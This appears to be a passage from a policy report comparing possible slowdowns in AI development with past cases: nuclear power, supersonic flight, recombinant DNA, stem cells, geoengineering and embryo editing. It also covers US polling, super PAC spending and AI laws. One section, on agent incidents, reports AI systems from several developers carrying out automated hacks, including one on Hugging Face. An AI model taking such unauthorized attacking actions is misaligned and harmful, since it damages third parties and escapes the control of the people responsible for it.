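Counting reactors when they open makes it hard to know what caused the break. Construction starts worldwide had peaked in 1976, ten years before Chernobyl, and reactor openings peaked in 1985. Openings would have fallen in the late 1980s even without an accident, because builders were running out of plants to finish. France had also built most of the reactors it needed, while China and South Korea, in the other group of countries, were at an earlier stage. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), an earlier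 version of the research, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. Delays could have reduced openings immediately, but they can't explain the lack of American orders after 1978.

Italian voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and by 1990 the country had closed all four of its plants. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) notes that when a later government tried to revive nuclear power, 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Germany decided the same year to close its reactors and shut the last ones in 2023.

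### The nuclear revival

AI has helped bring American nuclear power back into favor. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in September 2019, fifteen years before its license ran out. Physics Today lists cheap gas and slow growth in electricity demand among the reasons for such early closures. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the plant's power for 20 years, and the owner has since been working to reopen it. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* argues that the revival almost exclusively serves AI companies and that competition with China has become an excuse to relax safety standards.

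In May 2025 President Trump set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity to 400 GW by 2050 and told regulators to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Faster licensing won't restore the construction experience the industry has lost. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, finished in 2023 and 2024, cost more than $35 billion against an original estimate of $14 billion. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers at Vogtle and at a similar project in South Carolina placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. France had the same trouble after a long gap in construction. Its new reactor at Flamanville started up in 2024, twelve years late and at about four times the original budget. Large reactors ordered now are unlikely to produce power before the 2030s, so for the next few years AI developers will get far more of their new electricity from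 gas than from new reactors.

### Supersonic passenger flight

In the 1960s the American government paid most of the cost of developing a Boeing airliner that would fly at nearly three times the speed of sound. Any aircraft flying faster than sound produces a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration had military jets make 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months, and 27% of the residents surveyed said they could never learn to live with them. Opponents of the airliner objected to the noise, the cost and possible damage to the atmosphere. Congress ended the program in March 1971, after the government had spent about $1 billion.

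In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over American land. The rule limited speed rather than noise, so companies had little reason to develop quieter supersonic aircraft. It also kept supersonic aircraft off the busiest American routes, such as New York to Los Angeles.

The US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land removed much of the market for Concorde, but the airliner, which Britain and France developed together, would have been expensive to run anywhere. It carried about 100 passengers and burned several times as much fuel per person as a Boeing 747. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, before the ban took effect, though the FAA had proposed the ban in 1970 and they probably expected it. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the two countries' own airlines, and the last retired in 2003.

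In June 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and replace it with noise limits, with a permanent standard due by June 2027. The American company Boom had flown a small test aircraft faster than sound that January, without an audible boom on the ground. NASA's X-59, an experimental aircraft designed to turn the boom into a soft thump, first flew in October 2025. But no supersonic airliner is in service, and Boom has been aiming to introduce one around 2030. Meanwhile, it has begun selling a version of its engine as a gas turbine for AI data centers.

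### How AI differs

A reactor takes at least four years to build, and often more than ten, so new rules can arrive when much of the work is done but the owner has earned nothing. AI developers release new models every few months and can usually apply a new rule to the next one. Data centers are more like reactors because companies build them on site with borrowed money, but most of the money goes to servers made in factories. Koomey and colleagues argue that factory production is why solar panels got cheaper and reactors didn't. If a county refuses a data center, chip factories in Taiwan keep producing for customers elsewhere and improving their methods with experience.

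AI developers can also keep more of the value they create than nuclear utilities could. Lang estimates that faster growth in nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths, mainly from air pollution, but no utility could have charged for that. Utilities could sell only the electricity, which coal and gas plants also supplied, so they lost little by building those plants instead. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this as the main reason to doubt that nuclear power was ever as tempting as its total benefits suggest. An AI developer that stopped building frontier models would lose customers to competitors and would lose the help of better models in its own research.

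AI differs from nuclear power most in how developers learn. Reactor developers learned mainly by building full-size plants for customers, so progress nearly stopped when orders did. AI researchers learn a lot from experiments inside their own companies. If a government banned hospitals and banks from using new models, developers would lose revenue and some information about how the models fail in practice, but a rich developer could keep training better ones. For AI to stall as nuclear power did, governments would probably have to limit training or the compute used for it.

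## Public opinion and laws on AI development

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but no law in force in the United States or the European Union limits how much compute a developer may use to train a model. For that concern to become federal law, enough voters have to choose candidates because of it, and then Congress has to pass a bill that the president will sign. States can act sooner, but Congress can override them. So far, American lawmakers have mostly required developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

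### What Americans want and how much they care

In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The share who said too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports from the same poll that about eight in ten want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half want it to give high priority to competing with China.

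Support for regulation is about as broad. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. In June, 86% of the likely voters surveyed for AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Navigator is a progressive polling project and the institute favors regulation, but AP-NORC, which has no such leaning, got results in the same direction.

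However, people can agree with a position in a poll without caring much about it. Politicians respond more to an issue's *salience*, or how much it matters to people when they vote. On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That left roughly three in ten for everything else, including AI. But more than half of voters called data centers a major factor, though not the most crucial one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*.

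Voters who worry about AI also have no obvious party to support. In Labow's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

### The agent incidents and the next accident

In the spring of 2026, Goldstein thought Washington was years from a consensus on AI's security risks (*Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*). AI systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta then carried out automated hacks, including one on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Davenport's *Three Approaches to Slowing AI Down* counts the hacks among the reasons for the industry's worsening image. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. According to Lexie White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, he had changed his mind because of the Hugging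 Face hack and AI's growing role in improving AI.

Within weeks of the incidents, senators drafted several bills and held a hearing on "rogue" agents, where Republican Josh Hawley proposed making companies liable for their agents' attacks. Public opinion moved much less. The six-point rise in Navigator's polling took ten months, and some of it may reflect anger about data centers or fear for jobs. The incidents seem to have persuaded politicians to act on a concern that most voters already had.

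Many people expect a worse accident to lead to stronger laws on AI. In its questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order*, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked experts how much each of seven possible events would change their estimate of how coherent international AI governance would be by 2035, if the event happened within three years. It did not ask which event was the most likely trigger for change. Yet Davenport reports that 70% of the experts considered a major AI accident the most likely trigger, and CFR's own summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, by Brandt and Segal, uses almost the same words.

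The full results are in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, also by Brandt and Segal. More than 70% of respondents thought a serious accident would make governance more coherent, and more than 70% thought the same of a binding treaty, compared with 44% for large protests. "Coherent" meant that all major countries follow common, enforced rules, whether strict or lenient. More than 60% also expected an accident to concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands.

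The survey's 362 respondents were mostly recruited from CFR's membership, and about a third of them answered only the first two of the four sections. Of those who rated their knowledge, 39% considered themselves familiar with AI's technical side. The survey therefore shows that foreign-policy experts think an accident would help to unify the rules, but not that they expect one or think it would slow AI development.

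In a separate survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 4% a year, or 11% over the next three years. The real risk probably changes as AI improves, but on this estimate a disaster is unlikely to bring regulation soon. Even a large accident might not stop a healthy industry, since American nuclear power was already in decline before Three Mile Island.

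### Campaign money in the midterms

AI companies and their critics also tried to influence who would write the laws. Much of their money went through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard. It received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

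The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI law who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Other legislators may have taken the industry's spending as a warning against writing such laws, but it didn't get the industry a friendlier member of Congress.

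After the primaries, the super PACs mostly avoided close contests. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The most they spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. On election day, voters also restricted data centers in nearly all the local ballot measures on the subject.

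This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Most Republicans backed by AI money lost, including some whom Public First supported, but the election gave Democrats control of Congress, and some of these candidates would have lost anyway. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' victory to anger about data centers. The industry also still has money to spend. At Furman's estimate of $840 billion a year, American companies spend $79 million on data centers about every 50 minutes.

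The new Congress will probably be less friendly to data centers. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes a scale from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). Republicans in the outgoing Congress averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97. But legislators can oppose data centers without wanting to limit what developers train in them.

### Bills that stall and the fight over state laws

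The Senate came closest to a strong federal law in September. On September 10, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. The negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. A day after Gold's report, senators were disagreeing over how far to go, and by September 29 the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

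Other bills got no further. John Kennedy, a Republican, wanted a "kill switch" for AI, the independent Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and Hawley had a safety bill. In mid-September none of the three had a date for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Senate can pass a bill quickly if no senator objects, but *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill by the Democrat Mark Warner.

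Even if Democrats control Congress, President Trump will remain the largest obstacle to a law slowing AI development, which he opposes because he fears that China would gain an advantage. He can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), even Republican Senator Josh Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

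State legislatures have passed more AI laws, and the industry has tried to get the federal government to block them. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, by Stan (2026), says the super PACs are spending mainly to block state AI rules. In May 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing such rules. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) expected voters to turn against the ban. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds. But an executive order can't cancel a state law, and by Davenport's count states had enacted eight AI laws by the summer of 2026.

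A federal law overriding state AI laws could strengthen or weaken regulation. If Congress replaced the state laws with a federal power to block models, developers would face a stricter rule than any state has adopted. Replacing them with voluntary standards would remove the main binding safety rules that frontier developers now face in the United States.

### What the rules require

Most of the rules in force or under discussion apply after a developer has trained a model.

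| Measure | Limits on training | Limits on release or use | Testing and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None | Bans some uses; regulators can order a model off the market | Required for the largest models |
| California's SB 53 | None | None | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | None | Similar, with faster incident reports |
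| White House Accord | None | None | Voluntary controls and audits |
| FTC inquiry | None so far | None so far | Compulsory documents and testimony |
| Senate draft of September 2026 | None reported | Government could block unsafe models | A legal duty of care |

The EU's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers than any other AI law in force. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3% of worldwide revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with OpenAI's revenue of $50 billion. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. But the Act exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market,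 so a company could train a model in Texas and keep using it there.

Europe's best-known postponement affects a different part of the Act, the detailed requirements for companies that use AI for "high-risk" purposes such as hiring or deciding who gets a loan. These were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The delay helps businesses that use AI in Europe, but it makes almost no difference to how fast OpenAI or Google can train a new model.

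California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, or about 0.002% of OpenAI's annual revenue. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and banned them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm.

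New York's RAISE Act lost a similar provision. The legislature's June 2025 version would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Lawmakers in both states had proposed blocking dangerous models, but the final laws instead require developers to describe the risks. New York's law also requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

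The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, may have more power over developers than the states do. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, by CBS News (October 2026), describes an inquiry in which the FTC has so far only demanded information. But in earlier privacy cases, the commission made companies delete algorithms built from improperly collected data. An order to delete a frontier model would be a severe penalty, though the FTC would first have to show that the developer had broken the law, and the company could appeal for years.

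AI companies' newest commitments are not legally binding. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #83*.) On December 3, the companies met officials and agreed on deadlines (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety and announce how it will introduce controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then.

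A company could meet all these deadlines without delaying a training run. It could also change its mind about the audits. In 2026, Anthropic was not required to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute and chose not to. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the Accord binding. Auditors would then matter much more, particularly if a bad audit could stop a company from releasing a model.

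Even a power to block releases would have a limited effect on the frontier. Suppose a regulator took three months to test each new model. The public would get every model three months late, but the delay wouldn't grow from one model to the next if developers kept training in the meantime. Developers could also use untested models in their own research, which is the source of much of the present acceleration. To slow that research, a law would have to cover training or internal use. The Sanders bill would, and so would part of the legislation Amodei proposed in November.

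### Measured effects of regulation on innovation

Economists have found that rules can reduce innovation even when they don't forbid it. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen matched French companies' tax records from 1994 to 2007 with their patents. Companies that reached 50 employees took on extra legal duties, such as setting up a works council and sharing profits with staff. Larger companies were generally more likely to patent, but the share of companies that patented dropped just below the threshold, where adding a few employees would have been expensive.

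A second test helps rule out the possibility that less inventive companies just happen to stay small. When demand rose in their export markets, most companies patented more, but companies with just under 50 employees increased their patenting much less. Aghion and colleagues fitted an economic model to these patterns and estimate that the rules acted like a 2.5% tax on profits and reduced innovation in the whole economy by about 5.4%. The loss was in minor improvements. Companies near the threshold produced about as many radical inventions as before, presumably because a breakthrough is worth the cost of growing past 50 employees.

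Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, had a much larger effect. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. After the law took effect in May 2018, about a third of the apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Using a model of the market, the economists estimate that in the long run people use apps about a third less than they would have without the law. They argue that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so the apps that were never released would have included some hits. But the study mainly compares the periods before and after the law, so other changes in the app market could account for part of the fall.

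Neither result carries over well to frontier AI. The French companies could avoid the rules by staying small, but OpenAI's revenue is a hundred times California's $500 million threshold, and it won't shrink to avoid a reporting duty. Most of the app developers earned little, so even a modest legal bill could exceed an app's profits. If complying with AI rules cost $50 million a year, it would take half the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million but only 0.1% of OpenAI's. Such rules could therefore leave the leading developers with fewer competitors while hardly slowing them down.

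Both studies also examined rules that companies could satisfy by paying, whereas no payment would make a training run above a compute cap legal. Nuclear power is a closer comparison for a rule that makes companies wait, because the builders who suffered most had already spent large sums on unfinished plants. A six-month suspension of training would hurt a developer with $30 billion of idle chips far more than any fine in California's law.

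## Research and products held back on ethical grounds

A moral objection can stop research that no law or treaty forbids, because scientists need other people's approval at nearly every step. A biologist depends on colleagues to review papers and share materials, and on an agency or donor to pay for the laboratory. Anyone who experiments on people also needs permission from an ethics board, a committee that reviews each study in advance, and medical journals generally refuse studies done without it. Patent owners can impose moral conditions too. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts licenses some of the most precise gene-editing tools and forbids licensees to use them to change DNA that a person would pass on to children, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026).

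Ethics boards and regulators also have a personal reason to be cautious. As AI Impacts points out, people blame an official who approves something harmful but seldom one who turns down something good. A volunteer's death in a trial can be traced to the board that approved it, but nobody can identify the thousand patients who died because a treatment came a year late. American ethics boards date from a 1974 law that Congress passed after the Tuskegee scandal, in which government doctors had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Opponents of risky trials still cite Tuskegee.

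### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was making recombinant DNA by combining DNA from different species, including a monkey virus that can cause tumors in rodents. Robert Pollack, a colleague at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, worried that this DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that is widely used in research and lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain that laboratory staff were safe, and put off further experiments. Other researchers carried on, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where the genes worked.

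In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on some experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. The moratorium covered experiments with animal tumor viruses and experiments that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested, but all of them complied.

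About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, and decided, though not unanimously, to resume the research under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued those rules in July 1976. The rules set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to laboratories with airlocks and exit showers. For some experiments, researchers also had to use bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

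NIH could enforce this without a new law because it funded the vast majority of the research and could withhold its money. Congress considered several bills but passed none. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than NIH and stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months before adopting its own ordinance.

The voluntary moratorium had also lasted about seven months, and probably no more than a few dozen laboratories could have broken it. Some had money at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the patents eventually earned about $255 million. But nobody had a product to sell yet, so a short delay cost little.

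The field then grew quickly. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, scientists made human insulin in bacteria two years later, and American regulators approved it in 1982. The best-known breach of NIH's rules came in 1977, when researchers in San Francisco admitted using a ring of bacterial DNA that NIH hadn't yet certified. NIH began to relax the rules in 1978, as experience showed that the dangers were small. It still has rules for this research in 2026, but they are much looser, and the experiments that worried Berg are now routine.

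### Covid vaccines and deliberate infection

In a *human challenge trial*, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then infect them on purpose, instead of waiting for them to catch the disease by chance as in an ordinary trial. Pfizer began enrolling about 43,000 people in an ordinary trial of its covid vaccine in late July 2020, and had to wait for at least 164 of them to catch covid before the final analysis, which it announced in November. A challenge trial might have needed only a hundred or so volunteers and a few weeks to test whether the vaccine worked, once researchers had prepared a suitable dose of virus.

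Drug companies and ethics boards were reluctant to infect healthy people with Covid-19 because it had no reliable treatment. Britain was the first to go ahead, in March 2021, with an ethics committee's approval. It had already been vaccinating the public for three months. Researchers gave the virus to 36 healthy adults under 31, and none became seriously ill.

AI Impacts thinks such trials could have made vaccines available more than a month earlier, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the loss at 100,000 to a million lives and at least $1 trillion. The upper end is hard to believe, because factories could make so few doses in early 2021 that earlier approval would have protected only a small part of the world. Regulators would also still have wanted a large trial to look for side effects.

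Only a handful of vaccine makers had to hold back from challenge trials, and they had little to gain by defying the medical profession. Pfizer and Moderna could expect to sell their doses whether approval came in October or December. These trials are still legal in 2026 but uncommon. AI Impacts counts at least 60 worldwide between 1970 and 2018, compared with about 6,000 trials of treatments for covid alone.

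### Limits on stem cell funding

James Thomson, at the University of Wisconsin, isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. These cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types, but scientists obtained them by destroying embryos a few days old, which many Americans consider the taking of a life. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal money for research on *cell lines* (cultures that keep renewing themselves) that already existed, but not on new ones. Companies, private donors and states could still fund research on both.

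The policy provided the first federal grants for this research, but many scientists had hoped for much more. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured how the limits affected American research output. They took 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, a gene-silencing method that dates from the same year and that no government restricted. They then counted the later papers citing each group, separately for American and foreign authors. If American scientists fell behind foreign ones in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was the likely reason.

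American stem cell research was 35–40% below the expected level overall. The shortfall was 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007, though for 2007 alone it was no longer statistically significant. Scientists at the top 25 research universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Anyone who worked with both approved and unapproved lines had to keep two separate laboratories, which was easier at a rich university. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Other researchers found partners in countries with looser rules, and papers by Americans with foreign co-authors fell significantly only in 2001. State money arrived too late to start the recovery, as the first state grants were awarded by New Jersey in December 2005.

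The timing casts doubt on whether Bush's policy caused the fall. American output was already 51% below expectations in 2001, though Bush announced the policy only that August and Furman and colleagues assume that projects take six months to a year to reach publication. They think uncertainty after the 2000 election explains the early fall. But papers from the first half of 2001 mostly came from projects that began before anyone knew who had won. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were also expanding their commitment to stem cells, so some of the American shortfall may reflect growth abroad.

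The limits applied to every federally funded laboratory in the United States, but not to foreign scientists or privately funded Americans. Biotechnology companies such as Geron, which had funded some of Thomson's work, could therefore keep looking for treatments. President Obama lifted the limits in 2009. By then Shinya Yamanaka in Japan had turned ordinary adult cells into something very like embryonic stem cells, which gave scientists with moral objections another way to do similar research.

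In January 2026, NIH introduced a narrower restriction, pausing approval of new embryonic stem cell lines while it considered whether researchers still need them (NIH, 2026). Researchers could still use the 503 lines already approved. The last approval had come in December 2023, so the pause probably stopped little work at first. Stem cell scientists object that newer lines could fill gaps in the existing collection, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*. The scientists also have more to lose than in 2001, because treatments made from embryonic cells are now in late-stage American trials for type 1 diabetes and Parkinson's disease.

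### Solar geoengineering

Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth by putting sulfur into the stratosphere, where it forms particles that reflect sunlight. Aircraft could do the same deliberately. AI Impacts estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and could prevent $1–10 trillion a year in damage from climate change. Climate scientists long avoided even studying it, partly because they feared that governments would use it as an excuse not to cut emissions. In 2006, the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen called for research, and the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

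Outdoor experiments have been much harder to carry out. In September 2011, British researchers announced SPICE, a project that would test equipment by spraying water from a balloon. They postponed it the same month after bad press, and more than 50 organizations eventually signed a letter against it. When the team canceled the test in 2012, its lead scientist cited a conflict of interest over a patent. Harvard's SCoPEx project planned a balloon flight over northern Sweden in 2021 that would not release any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and Swedish environmental groups demanded that Harvard call it off. About a month later the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold, and Harvard gave up the experiment in 2024.

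Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimates that protest raised the chance of cancellation by 30–60 percentage points for SCoPEx and by 10–30 for SPICE. These are informed guesses by someone who has taken part in AI protests and spent only a few hours on each case. Ranking SCoPEx higher still seems right, because a patent dispute could also explain the end of SPICE but not the end of SCoPEx's Swedish flight.

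Opponents of geoengineering often argue that nobody has shown it to be safe. AI Impacts notes that this is partly because opponents have succeeded in stopping the experiments scientists would need to produce that evidence.

A few people have ignored the norm on a tiny scale. The American start-up Make Sunsets, which sells "cooling credits", released balloons in Mexico in 2022, each carrying less than 10 grams of sulfur. Mexico announced a ban in January 2023. An independent British researcher also flew two secret tests with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Cooling the planet by one degree Celsius would take roughly ten million tons of sulfur dioxide a year, or about 500 billion balloons like Make Sunsets'.

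Better-funded work has followed. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particles, which it hopes governments will pay for. That year a British government agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the Earth, including small outdoor experiments. But Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024 and Florida did so in 2025, partly because of conspiracy theories about aircraft trails.

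The norm against outdoor geoengineering experiments is therefore weaker in 2026 than it was a decade ago. It lasted as long as it did because only a few university teams wanted to run them, and universities care about their reputations. No company had much reason to pay for cooling the planet, because almost everyone would share the benefits. A government might have more reason to, and a large country could afford the whole program by itself.

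### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Europeans objected to genetically modified (GM) crops partly as a health risk and partly as an interference with nature by large companies. In October 1998 the European Union stopped approving new GM crops, without passing a law to do so. Harrison thinks protests made this halt 30–50 percentage points more likely. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled against the EU in 2006. Approvals had resumed by then, but mostly for imports. European farmers still grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, nearly all of it in Spain. A 2015 law lets each EU country forbid cultivation, and more than half have done so.

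Seed companies such as Monsanto and Bayer had the most to gain from selling genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe, and they were few enough for regulators to watch easily. But Europe mainly restricted growing the crops. European livestock eat large amounts of GM soy from the Americas, where companies kept improving GM crops for farmers. BASF, a German chemical company, moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012 because too few people in Europe accepted the technology.

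After more than 25 years, the EU is loosening its rules for newer techniques. In December 2025, negotiators for its governments and Parliament agreed to treat many gene-edited plants much like conventional ones if the changes could also have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides don't qualify. Older GM crops, which carry genes from other species, stay under the strict rules.

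### Cloning and gene-edited babies

In 1996 scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult sheep. Dozens of countries responded by banning the cloning of people, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it. The US Congress never passed a ban, though several states did. No one has yet shown that a cloned person exists. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, announced the birth of a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced any evidence.

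Practical problems, as well as moral revulsion, have held back human cloning. Dolly the sheep was the only success in 277 attempts. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method, having implanted 79 embryos to get two healthy animals. Trying this with people would probably cause many miscarriages and might produce sick children. It would also make little money, because infertile couples have safer options. Companies do clone dogs and horses for paying customers, so people still practice the basic technique.

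Scientists have already broken the norm against editing the genes of future children. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

In the United States, Congress has blocked births from edited embryos for about a decade with a paragraph of roughly 100 words in its annual spending bills. The paragraph prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would begin a pregnancy with such an embryo. Congress has to renew it each year, but much of the industry supports the restraint. Three organizations for cell and gene therapy called in 2025 for a ten-year global ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize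 CRISPR babies*.

Their caution is easy to understand, because an edit can change some of an embryo's cells and miss others. A clinic can safely test only a few cells before a pregnancy, and those may look fine while others carry errors, which the child could pass on.

The medical market for inherited editing is also very small, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, cited by Undark, found that probably fewer than a dozen US births a year are to couples whose embryos would all be affected. A company that wanted many customers would have to offer something else. At a meeting in Berkeley in 2025, Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, argued that inherited editing is useful only for enhancement, such as making children taller or smarter. Experts doubt that editing would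 do much for intelligence, which depends on a great many genes and on upbringing.

Even so, the start-up Preventive has raised money from Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and from OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Silicon Valley’s race to produce genetically engineered humans*. Business Standard (2025) reports that Preventive has promised to publish its results and to avoid clinical trials until it has shown that editing is safe. The company has also reportedly considered running experiments in the United Arab Emirates.

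Two competitors, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, have closed because of money problems and internal conflict, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Manhattan's co-founder Cathy Tie then started Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that by September 2026 the company was testing its method on cells in New York.

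Berry told the Berkeley audience that a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. The three therapy organizations think it would take much more than a decade to understand the risks. Both estimates could be right, because a clinic in a country with lax rules wouldn't have to wait for the safety research. A single team can break the norm, as He Jiankui showed, but no clinic has openly offered the procedure in the eight years since his announcement. For now, the norm seems strong enough to prevent an industry from forming.

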